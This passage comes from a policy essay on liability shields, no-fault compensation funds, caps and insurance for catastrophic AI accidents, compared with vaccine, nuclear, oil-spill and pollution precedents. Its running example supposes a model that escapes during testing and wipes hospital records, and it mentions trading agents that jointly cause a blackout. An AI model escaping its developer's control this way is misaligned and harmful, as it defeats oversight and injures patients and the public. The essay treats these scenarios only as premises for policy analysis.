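The fund also depends on politics. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, wants the program to cover more conditions, including autism. The special masters considered thousands of autism claims in the 2000s and found no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism. KFF reports fears that covering such a common condition would bankrupt the fund. Paying $50,000 to each of 100,000 children would cost $5 billion, more than the fund holds.

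In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those against flu and rotavirus. A federal court put the new schedule on hold on March 16. A vaccine enters the compensation program only after the CDC recommends it, so the Congressional Research Service (2026) examined how the shorter schedule could affect injury claims if it took effect. In October health secretary Kennedy began a department-wide effort to document health problems that people report after vaccination, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. The program's injury table still listed 14 injuries for 16 types of vaccine.

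### The emergency program

A separate and much less generous fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), covers injuries from vaccines, drugs and equipment used in a public health emergency. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can protect manufacturers, distributors and medical staff from lawsuits by declaring an emergency. Injured people can then apply only to the CICP, unless they can prove willful misconduct.

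| | Routine vaccines (VICP) | Emergency products (CICP) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an injury | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof, if the injury is not on a table | More likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, [and] valid" medical and scientific evidence |
| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to the courts | Health department staff, with no court review |
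| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Petitioner's lawyer | Usually paid by the program | Not paid |
| Source of the money | Tax on each dose | Whatever Congress provides |

COVID-19 overwhelmed this program. GAO found that the program received about 27 times as many claims in response to the pandemic as in its first decade. By June 2026 it had decided 7,407 of 14,152 COVID-19 claims, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had found 109 of the decided claims (1.5%) eligible and paid 60.

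More than a third of the decided claims failed because people applied after the one-year deadline, and even more failed because people didn't send the medical records. Of the 1,566 claims decided on the medical evidence, 7% succeeded. Some of the others may have been weak claims that a lawyer would have screened out, but the program doesn't pay for lawyers. Most payments are small. KFF counted 81 in the program's history, for all emergencies, and 60 were below $10,000.

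No injury table exists for COVID-19 products, so each applicant has to prove causation. In July 2026 the health department planned to propose a table in November, almost six years after the first vaccinations, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. The protection from lawsuits took effect in February 2020 and currently runs to the end of 2029.

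Claims after an AI catastrophe would resemble those from the pandemic more than the steady flow of routine vaccine claims, because thousands of people would apply at once for injuries that nobody had studied. At its 2025 pace, VICP would need 38 years to decide the claims of 50,000 injured people.

### Why a fund might suit AI

A no-fault fund would pay many people who would lose in court. If an escaped model wiped a hospital's records and patients then died, their families would not have to show which test the developer should have run. People harmed by a blackout that ten trading agents caused together could collect even if each developer blamed the other nine. Victims of a model from a bankrupt startup or a foreign company could also collect, provided the law covered such models and someone had paid into the fund for them.

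One argument for compensation funds is that they protect the supply of vaccines. Vaccination also protects people who never had the shot, so a manufacturer earns only part of the value it creates. If it had to pay for all the harm its vaccine caused, it might stop making a product that society badly wants.

Something similar could be true of AI. Suppose the model in the running example earns its developer $300 million a year and gives other people $200 million in benefits they don't pay for. With the precaution in place, it costs society $350 million a year, counting the accident risk. The model is worth running, but a developer that had to bear the full cost would shut it down. A shield from lawsuits could keep it running. So could a subsidy of $50 million a year, which would leave the developer's reason to be careful intact.

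DTP vaccine manufacturers were leaving the market when Congress set up the vaccine compensation fund. There is much less sign of a shortage in AI, where developers are expanding without any comparable protection from lawsuits.

An injury table would also be hard to write for AI. Doctors can compare millions of people who had the same vaccine, and the list of known injuries is short. But frontier models change every few months and can do harm in many ways. Officials could still write a table after a particular accident. For example, if the developer's logs show that an escaped model entered a network, officials might presume that it caused any loss of records there within ten days.

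### What keeps a manufacturer careful when nobody can sue

The tax does not reward safety, because a manufacturer that halved the risk of its vaccine would still pay the same amount. Flu vaccine and the standard polio shot both carry a 75-cent tax. Yet since 2006, according to HRSA, the program has compensated about three petitions for every million doses of flu vaccine distributed, and fewer than one for every ten million doses of the polio shot. The comparison is rough because many flu claims are for shoulder injuries, which usually come from a badly placed needle.

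Vaccine safety therefore rests mostly on regulation. A company needs the FDA's permission to begin trials in people. It must show that the vaccine is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency inspects its factories. The 1986 Act added a national system for reporting bad reactions and required the health secretary to promote safer childhood vaccines. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on this structure in his majority opinion in *Bruesewitz*, writing that Congress had left judgments about vaccine design to federal experts instead of juries.

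Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the FDA can approve a safe and effective vaccine even when a safer one is possible. Without lawsuits over design, she argued, nobody would make manufacturers keep up with the science. Still, American children got a safer pertussis vaccine in the 1990s, after the liability shield took effect, and federal money helped pay for the trials.

Approval also can't catch every danger. According to Congressional Research Service figures, about five in every million people given an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 have a severe allergic reaction. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including even one case, so regulators have to keep monitoring a product after it goes on sale. In April 2021 they paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses.

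That system works because a vaccine hurts people one at a time, so regulators can halt its use after the sixth case. The AI accident in the running example does all its damage at once, so a regulator that waited for the first case would be too late, unless it had warning from near misses.

Frontier models, unlike vaccines, do not need approval from an American agency before release. Among developers' own proposals, the closest to vaccine approval is a list of options from Anthropic (2026). Those options include letting an agency fine a developer for releasing a model with inadequately controlled risks, or stop it from deploying more models until it has corrected a violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

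These powers are weaker than the FDA's. Developers would not need permission to test or release a model, and the model in the example escapes during testing. Under one of the suggested safeguards, the agency could act only on a specific failure, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger.

### Shields proposed for AI

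Several AI proposals would copy the manufacturers' protection without the fund. One is SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Two others are the federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, and California's SB 813, from the same year. The law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) describes a fourth, which the White House sent to Congress in March. Anthropic's framework takes the opposite position on immunity.

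| Proposal | Effect on lawsuits | What the developer must do | Fund for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shields developers from claims over "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Publish safety and transparency reports | No |
| RISE Act | Shields developers from claims over errors when professionals, such as doctors, use AI to serve clients | Publish technical documents about the model and keep them current | No |
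| California SB 813, early version | Gives certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage | Get a certificate from a private body that the state has approved | No |
| White House framework | Stops states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models | Nothing specified | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Gives no immunity for following the rules | Test models, publish the results, hire outside evaluators and report incidents | No |

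Critical harms under SB 3444 include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and a criminal's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The shield would therefore begin roughly where damages become large enough to threaten a developer. If an escaped model killed 60 hospital patients and did no other damage, their families could sue as usual, but if it killed 120, the families would have to prove that the developer had been at least reckless.

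SB 3444 would leave developers liable for small accidents and excuse them from most large ones, which is almost the reverse of Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses.

OpenAI told Wired that it supports approaches like this because they focus on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also argued for a federal framework instead of differing state rules, and the bill would lapse if Congress passed overlapping rules. The duty to publish reports may help reduce serious harm, but the shield works against that aim. A developer could publish an accurate report of a serious danger, leave the danger in place, and keep its protection unless a court found that reckless.

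The RISE Act matters less for catastrophes because it concerns cases where a professional uses an AI system, such as a doctor who relies on one and misses a tumour. The patient could still sue the doctor, who would be expected to know the system's limits from the published documents. If a model escaped, its victims would have no such professional to sue.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers who volunteer for private oversight get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. SB 813 is similar. It comes closest to vaccine regulation because an outside reviewer would have to judge the model. But that reviewer would be a private organization that depends on developers applying to it, whereas a vaccine manufacturer cannot choose a more lenient regulator than the FDA.

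The White House proposal would mostly affect cases in which a criminal misuses a model. If terrorists built a biological weapon with a model whose developer had ignored repeated warnings about that use, a state might be unable to penalize the developer. Proskauer finds the limits of this protection unclear, because states would keep their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. By contrast, a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released the same week would let people sue in some circumstances. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the administration's later insistence that developers answer for harm under existing law.

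Anthropic wants Congress to leave state injury law alone. Under its framework, complying with federal safety rules would not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". Anthropic asks for safe harbors only for narrower purposes, such as letting developers share information about attacks. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

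That position keeps whatever incentive the courts now provide. But the framework contains nothing to compensate victims beyond what a developer owns.

### The example with lawsuits barred

Suppose Congress bars lawsuits against AI developers and creates a no-fault fund. The $50 billion developer pays a flat levy of $500 million a year, the same as the full risk-based fee. It still pays $500 million if it buys the $100 million precaution. Because the precaution doesn't reduce the levy, the developer would not buy even a version that cost $1 million.

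| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Paid to victims if the accident happens after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no fund | $25 million | $50 billion |
| Lawsuits barred, flat levy | $0 | $10 billion |
| The same fund, but it can sue a careless developer | $50 million | $60 billion |
| Lawsuits barred, levy halves with the precaution | $250 million | $5 billion |
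| Shield like SB 3444, no fund, skipping the precaution is not reckless | $0 | $0 |

These figures ignore interest and assume the government adds nothing. Under these assumptions, the flat levy leaves the victims worse off than if they had divided the developer's assets, because 20 years of payments come to only $10 billion. The routine vaccine program avoids this problem because the injuries it covers are small and spread over many years. Its entire trust fund would cover less than 1% of a $500 billion loss.

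The third arrangement borrows from the swine flu law, which let the government sue negligent manufacturers. This arrangement does better on both counts, but $50 million is only half of what the precaution costs. The levy in the fourth row is the same risk-based fee discussed earlier.

Under a shield like SB 3444, the developer's incentive to take the precaution would depend largely on what courts counted as reckless and how often victims could prove it. If skipping the precaution always counted as reckless and victims could always prove it, taking the precaution would save the developer $50 million a year, the same as under a negligence rule. If victims could prove it in only one case in five, the saving would fall to $10 million.

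A voluntary bargain like SB 813 has a different weakness, because the developer can decline it. The developer expects to pay at most $50 million a year in damages, so protection from lawsuits is worth no more than that to it. It would stay out and face lawsuits if the certifier required the $100 million precaution, and would join if it could go on skipping the precaution.

The remaining option is for an agency to order every developer to take the precaution and cut the levy to $250 million. This developer would then bear the full $350 million yearly cost of running a model, as it would under a risk-based fee. But the agency would have to find the next precaution without much help from the developer. A further $20 million measure that removed a tenth of the remaining risk would prevent $25 million in expected damage a year, yet the developer would save nothing by suggesting it.

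## Whether limits on liability make firms less careful

The running example assumes that a firm takes more care when it has more to lose. Researchers have tested that assumption in other industries, and their results are relevant to an old argument about liability caps.

Supporters of caps say that insolvency already limits what a firm can lose, so a cap set above its assets does not reduce its potential loss. Critics answer that caps and backstops are subsidies, and that companies take more risk when someone else pays for the losses. Both sides could accept that a cap below what a firm could pay weakens its incentive to be careful. The harder questions are how much firms could pay, how strongly they respond to that incentive, and whether a government would let the law decide who pays after a disaster.

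### Polluters with protected parents

Some of the best evidence comes from American factories. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million a site. The largest claims can bankrupt a company. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco, but both companies filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

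Companies often own their factories through subsidiaries. If a subsidiary can't pay to clean up its pollution, the EPA may try to collect from the parent company. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when it could. Some held a parent liable if it could control the subsidiary, while others required proof that the parent had run the polluting plant itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court adopted the second, narrower rule nationwide.

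Parent companies in some regions suddenly had less to lose, while little changed for those elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference to study 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 polluting plants each. They compared plants in different regions that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the change, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others.

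Output and employment at these plants barely changed, but improvements to equipment and production processes that would have cut pollution fell by 15–17%. Investors seem to have understood the stakes, because shares in the most exposed parent companies rose about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing.

The extra pollution came mostly from subsidiaries closer to insolvency. This fits the judgment-proof model, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. The effect was also stronger when the parent was near financial distress, or when its executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price.

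This is good evidence that a limit on liability can reduce care. But it doesn't refute the case for a high cap, because the ruling protected parent companies' money that a court could previously have taken. A cap above everything a firm owns would protect none of its assets. The study also measured routine pollution, and a company might respond differently to the risk of a disaster that it never expects to see.

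A rich AI developer could create the same protection. Suppose a technology company with $500 billion tested its models through a subsidiary that owned only $5 billion, and courts couldn't make the parent pay. The $100 million precaution from the running example would save the group $2.5 million a year instead of $250 million. Akey and Appel cite earlier work arguing that the risk of very large liabilities encourages companies to split off dangerous activities in roughly this way.

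### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to have at least $1 million of coverage for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Owners paid the same price for coverage whether their tanks were fiberglass or bare steel, which rusts.

By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund by raising the gasoline tax. Michigan closed its fund, so tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks.

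Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed leaks over 14 years. After the switch, owners closed or replaced the tanks most likely to leak, and the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighboring states that kept their funds. The researchers estimate that this avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs.

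Federal rules gave owners in Michigan and the neighboring states until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. That would have made leaks rarer in all of these states, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Some Michigan owners may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but failing to report a leak carried a penalty of $11,000 a day.

Owners had comparable cover before and after the switch. The main change was that the price began to depend on the tank, so the result is much stronger evidence against free backstops and flat levies than against caps. The result also comes from small businesses, for which one bad leak could cost more than the station would ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work on such firms when fines don't, because a small firm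 can escape a fine by going bankrupt.

An insurer can find out what a tank is made of and learn from thousands of leaks which kinds fail. It can't inspect a frontier model in the same way, and if a model might escape only once in 1,000 years, there will be too few escapes to learn from.

### What the nuclear cap is worth

Critics who call the Price-Anderson cap a subsidy usually mean the difference between what a reactor owner would pay for unlimited cover and what it pays now. Nobody sells unlimited cover, so in 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its price from the cover that insurers did sell. The premium for a layer of insurance roughly indicates how likely insurers think an accident of that size is, and Dubin and Rothwell extrapolated from those premiums to accidents far larger than any policy covered.

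| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990), before 1982 | About $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990), after Congress raised the cap in 1988 | About $22 million |
| Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998), revising the estimate for after 1988 | About $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | About $600,000 |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest. Part of the decline is real, because the cap rose from $560 million to more than $10 billion over the period and left less damage uncovered. But the two estimates for the years after 1988 differ by a factor of nine, even though the cap was the same for both.

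Most of the expected cost comes from accidents that have never happened in the United States, so extending the curve slightly differently can greatly change the estimate. Suppose accidents that exceed the cap do so by $50 billion on average. A subsidy of $22 million would then imply one such accident in about 2,300 reactor-years, while $600,000 would imply one in about 83,000. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without one. If the more pessimistic figure were right, the chance of having no such accident so far would be about one in six, so seven decades of experience can't rule that figure out.

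These economists estimated the cost that the cap moves to the public. None of them measured how carefully owners run their plants. The cost to the public can be much larger than the benefit to the owner, as with free government cover in the running example, because bankruptcy already protects the owner from much of the loss. A reactor owner could also lose its own plant in an accident, which gives it a reason to be careful even with a cap.

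### Moral hazard under terrorism cover

The evidence on terrorism insurance is even weaker. Through 2025, the Treasury had certified no attacks under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, so there are no federal claims from which to judge whether policyholders became careless.

Jeffrey Brown and three colleagues (2004) studied share prices around 13 events leading up to the law's passage in 2002. If the government's free reinsurance were simply a gift, shares in the industries most affected, such as construction, real estate and insurance, should have risen, but most of the effects were negative. One explanation the researchers offered was that the law lowered investors' hopes of federal help after the next attack. If that is right, investors had expected the government to pay even without a law, and to pay more than the formal program promised.

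Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani (2005) point out that some loss of caution might be harmless when the risk is terrorism. When one building puts up barriers, terrorists may attack the building next door, so the first owner's precaution partly moves the danger to someone else. But an AI developer that contains its models better doesn't make a rival's model more likely to escape. The comparison works only for deliberate misuse, where criminals might switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

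### Who paid after Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

Two disasters show how little a legal limit can matter. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal law capped the liability of BP, the well's operator, at $75 million for damages, excluding cleanup costs. In March 2011, a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japanese law made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit and without proof of fault.

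| | Deepwater Horizon | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit on damages | $75 million | None |
| Operator's market value just before | More than $180 billion | About ¥3.4 trillion |
| Total cost | About $65 billion, by BP's count in 2018 | ¥23.4 trillion, by the government's estimate in 2023 |
| Who bore it | Mostly BP's shareholders, with about $5 billion from its partners in the well | TEPCO and its shareholders, other nuclear companies, electricity customers and taxpayers |

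BP paid more than 800 times the cap, although much of the money went to cleanup and penalties, which the cap did not cover. BP waived the cap, but it might have lost that protection anyway, because the cap does not apply to gross negligence or violations of federal safety rules. A judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014. The company also wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf, and within two months of the explosion it agreed with the Obama administration to set aside $20 billion for claims.

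TEPCO couldn't pay. The law had required it to hold only ¥120 billion of cover for the site, about half a percent of the estimated ¥23.4 trillion cost (about $160 billion at the exchange rate of the time). Other estimates are higher, including more than $200 billion in the report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To keep Tokyo's electricity supplier from collapsing, the government set up a fund to finance the compensation, and in 2012 it put ¥1 trillion of capital into TEPCO and took control of it. TEPCO and the other nuclear companies are repaying the fund over decades, partly through electricity bills.

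The operator's wealth was a much better predictor of who would pay than the statute was. BP's bill was about a third of its market value, while TEPCO's was about seven times its own. The developer in the running example causes ten times as much damage as it can pay for, so it would be in TEPCO's position.

Neither rule guaranteed care. In 2008, TEPCO estimated internally that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 meters, but it had built no defenses against such a wave when one nearly that high struck three years later. Two disasters can't show whether caps make companies careless, because nobody knows how many accidents BP or TEPCO would have had under different laws. But the Japanese case gives reason to doubt that unlimited liability on paper will make a firm plan for a rare event.

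The rescue of TEPCO also did little for its shareholders, whose shares lost about 90% of their value within months. A government can pay victims in full and still let shareholders lose almost everything. A government backstop encourages carelessness mainly when it protects shareholders too.

### Whether AI developers could pay

In 2025, Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive an unexpected bill for $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions.

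The startups looked much weaker. Anthropic had revenue of roughly $2 billion a year and a valuation of about $60 billion, but most of that value was in software and skilled employees who could leave. OpenAI was worth $300 billion, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion in 2024. Trout thought its survival would depend on whether investors put in more money or rushed to sell. xAI had a smaller business than either, but it had a supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk.

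Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that developers' inability to pay was not the main reason to expect too little care. He asked readers to imagine a law requiring OpenAI and xAI each to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident, and doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently. He worried more about the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that safety research also benefits competitors. He acknowledges that his doubt is only an intuition, and a thought experiment about holding $20 billion can't show how a company would treat a $500 billion risk.

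#### Anthropic's finances in 2026

Anthropic could probably pay $20 billion now. Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that the company held more cash at the end of June than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) put its valuation at $965 billion after a funding round in May.

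The company's stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), although existing shareholders had also planned to sell. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

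Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, explains that about $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of notes and other financing, mainly because the company had become more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business brought in $3.93 billion more cash than it spent on operations.

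Victims still might not be able to collect $500 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, and one equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attached "a $441 billion asterisk" to the company's thriving business. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and many customers have made no long-term commitment. After a catastrophe, they could stop using Claude at once, while the rent would still be due. Missing some of those payments could also put the company in default on other contracts.

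BP could sell oil fields to pay claims from the Deepwater Horizon spill, but much of an AI developer's value lies in future profits, which an accident could wipe out, leaving the developer with less to pay claims.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the capacity to cover catastrophic AI losses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Franzen adds that some of the company's agreements with outside evaluators, who test its models, expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties. Anthropic also said it was unclear whether the limits on liability in its contracts would hold up.

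Companies have good legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so listing one doesn't mean they expect it to happen. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors. Still, because the prospectus warns of an uninsurable loss, Anthropic's directors could hardly claim later that nobody had thought of one.

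#### The example with a $2 trillion developer

These valuations weaken the usual argument for caps. When Trout suggested in 2024 that liability above roughly $200 billion would do little to make a developer more careful, that was far more than any AI startup was worth. It is now about a tenth of Anthropic's peak value, so a cap at that level might protect the company from damages it could pay.

The cap's effect would depend on what else the accident would cost the owners. Suppose the developer in the running example is worth $2 trillion instead of $50 billion. The owners could lose money through damages and lost customers. The $100 million precaution cuts the chance of both losses by 1 in 2,000.

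| Value lost because customers leave | Limit on damages | Damages paid | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $500 billion | $250 million |
| Nothing | $100 billion | $100 billion | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |
| $1.8 trillion | None | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| $1.8 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $950 million |
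| Nothing | Government pays everything | $0 | $0 |

The cap stops the developer from buying the precaution if the business would otherwise survive undamaged. If the accident would destroy most of the business, the cap hardly affects the incentive but halves what the victims receive. With a $100 billion cap, the precaution pays for itself once the owners expect an accident to lose them another $100 billion in business, which is only 5% of the company's value.

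A very valuable developer may therefore have enough reason to spend $100 million on containment whatever the liability rule, provided its managers believe the odds. But many precautions also take time. Even owners who believed an accident would wipe out the company's whole $2 trillion value would give up at most $1 billion (0.05% of that value) to halve the risk. If delaying a release by a month let a rival take business worth 1% of the company's value, the owners would lose $20 billion, so they would refuse to delay. Society would lose much less, because most of the $20 billion would go to the rival.

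Anthropic described the same trade-off in its prospectus. EconoTimes reports that the company said it may delay or restrict a model that needs more testing, but warned investors that doing so could affect its competitive position.

### Whether reputation and prosecution fill the gap

When the Supreme Court upheld the cap on nuclear liability, it expected an accident to hurt the utility badly in ways other than liability. But reputation may be a weak substitute for liability when the harm falls on people who don't do business with the firm. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied companies accused of breaking environmental laws. The companies' shares lost about as much value as the legal penalties would cost, apparently because investors expected the law to punish the companies but customers to keep buying from them.

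BP lost more than half its market value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. Much of that fall probably reflected the money investors expected BP to pay, so we can't tell from it what would have happened if the $75 million cap on damages had held.

Customers push AI developers to stop their models from inventing facts, but Trout points out that developers have little to show them for making a very rare catastrophe even less likely. A startup that must grow to keep its investors may see falling behind as a more immediate threat to its survival than a catastrophe.

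An accident at one AI developer can also damage the reputations of the others. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned about "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", including one that its own models did not cause. Suppose one developer's carelessness could cause an accident that would ruin five developers worth $50 billion each, including four that had done everything right. The accident would destroy $250 billion of value, but the careless developer would consider only its own $50 billion when deciding how careful to be.

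Share prices could give a developer a reason to be careful before an accident only if investors could see the risk changing. For a developer worth $2 trillion, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing that entire value has an expected cost of $2 billion a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. Ordinary news moves share prices by more than that in a day.

#### Criminal charges

Prison is the only penalty in this area that stays just as severe when the company runs out of money. It also falls on the managers who make the decisions, while fines fall mostly on shareholders. Executives who feared prison might take care even at a firm that couldn't pay a court judgment.

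Prosecutors rarely convict individuals over corporate disasters. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the 11 deaths on the Deepwater Horizon rig and agreed in 2012 to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case. Prosecutors also charged two of its supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and nobody went to prison for the disaster. In Japan, prosecutors declined to charge three former TEPCO executives over the Fukushima nuclear disaster, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. The court acquitted all three in 2019, and the last appeal failed in 2025.

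A case against an AI executive would probably be harder. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person was criminally careless about something a model did by itself, perhaps after hundreds of employees had worked on the model. Lying about safety tests would be easier to prove than causing the accident, because prosecutors could compare an executive's statements with the company's records.

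### What would settle the dispute

The factory study applies most directly to developers close to insolvency and to the richest AI companies, which could use subsidiaries to protect money that courts can now reach. The Michigan study is more useful for designing a fund or a backstop, since it suggests that a flat price misses much of the chance to prevent accidents. The nuclear subsidy figures can't be applied to AI because they depend on the odds of a severe reactor accident, which are themselves uncertain by a factor of dozens.

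Researchers will struggle to repeat the factory study for AI. Akey and Appel studied thousands of companies and a ruling that changed the law in only some regions. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, and each sells the same models nationwide, so a liability shield in Illinois would leave no unaffected group to compare them with.

Share prices won't provide much evidence either. For the $2 trillion developer, a $100 billion cap would cut expected damages from $500 million a year to $100 million. At a 5% discount rate, that saving is worth $8 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value. Akey and Appel could detect a 1% movement because they pooled many companies, but nobody could reliably detect a 0.4% movement in one newly listed stock.

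A better test would be to see what developers do when the law changes. If Congress capped liability at an amount that only the largest developers could pay, the supporters' argument from insolvency implies that only those developers would spend less on containment and testing. Cuts by small developers would count against that argument. After a strict liability law, researchers could check whether large companies moved their riskiest testing into subsidiaries with few assets. Corporate filings might show this within a year or two, long before the kind of accident the law was meant to prevent.

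## Whether insurers can price AI catastrophes and reduce them

Compulsory insurance, an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds would all make a developer pay for a disaster before it happens. But they would make the developer more careful only if taking precautions lowered the price. Private insurers gave owners of fuel tanks in Michigan this incentive, but scholars disagree about whether insurance would make AI safer or only spread the cost of accidents.

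### Insurers as private regulators

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money by preventing accidents. According to Trout, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers therefore do much of a regulator's work. They inspect their customers, charge the risky ones more and refuse to pay when a customer breaks the policy's terms. Some also pay for research. American car insurers crash-tested cars long before the federal government did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

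Anesthesiology is an even better example. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anesthesiologists and their insurers began pooling confidential claims files to find out what was killing patients. Insurers then cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the insurers' efforts don't explain the whole decline.

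Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often fail to reduce their customers' risks. An insurer that teaches a customer to work safely may lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the training. Critics also point out that insurers underprice risks to win business. A more serious problem is that a liability insurer pays for successful lawsuits, not for harm, so it can save as much by helping a customer hide evidence as by preventing an accident. Some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused on teaching those employers how to avoid lawsuits.

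Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can prevent losses effectively. The useful question is when insurance prevents more harm than it causes through moral hazard.

### Trout's two-step test

Trout first asks whether something already makes firms less careful than they should be. If nothing does, insurance can't make them more careful and may make them less so. He finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that injure strangers, because a firm may be judgment-proof, expect a government rescue, or fear falling behind its rivals. Overconfidence adds to the problem. If several companies estimate the danger of a new model, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release it first, and that estimate may be wrong. The company would soon discover its mistake if accidents were frequent, but it could stay wrong about a rare catastrophe for decades.

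Trout then asks whether an insurer would do the work needed to correct this. That depends on the customers, the risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the market. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Mutuals and specialists usually prevent losses better than general insurers do, and an insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit from its safety research.

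Negligence law can weaken an insurer's incentive to reduce risk, because courts tend to compare a firm with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could hold down its payouts by keeping that standard low. It would help the worst firms catch up but have little reason to pay for research that raised the standard for everyone. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best alongside strict liability.

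Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which did not fund this paper but led the work by Trout and colleagues. Several of them work for insurers and brokers. They would benefit if lawmakers required developers to buy more insurance, so their optimistic claims about insurance deserve more scrutiny than their admissions that it has failed.

### Two records: reactors and computer networks

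American Nuclear Insurers, the liability pool for US reactors, employs nuclear engineers and regularly sends inspectors to the plants. They give each site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. The ratings broadly agree with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own reports, so the pool seems able to tell which plants are safer.

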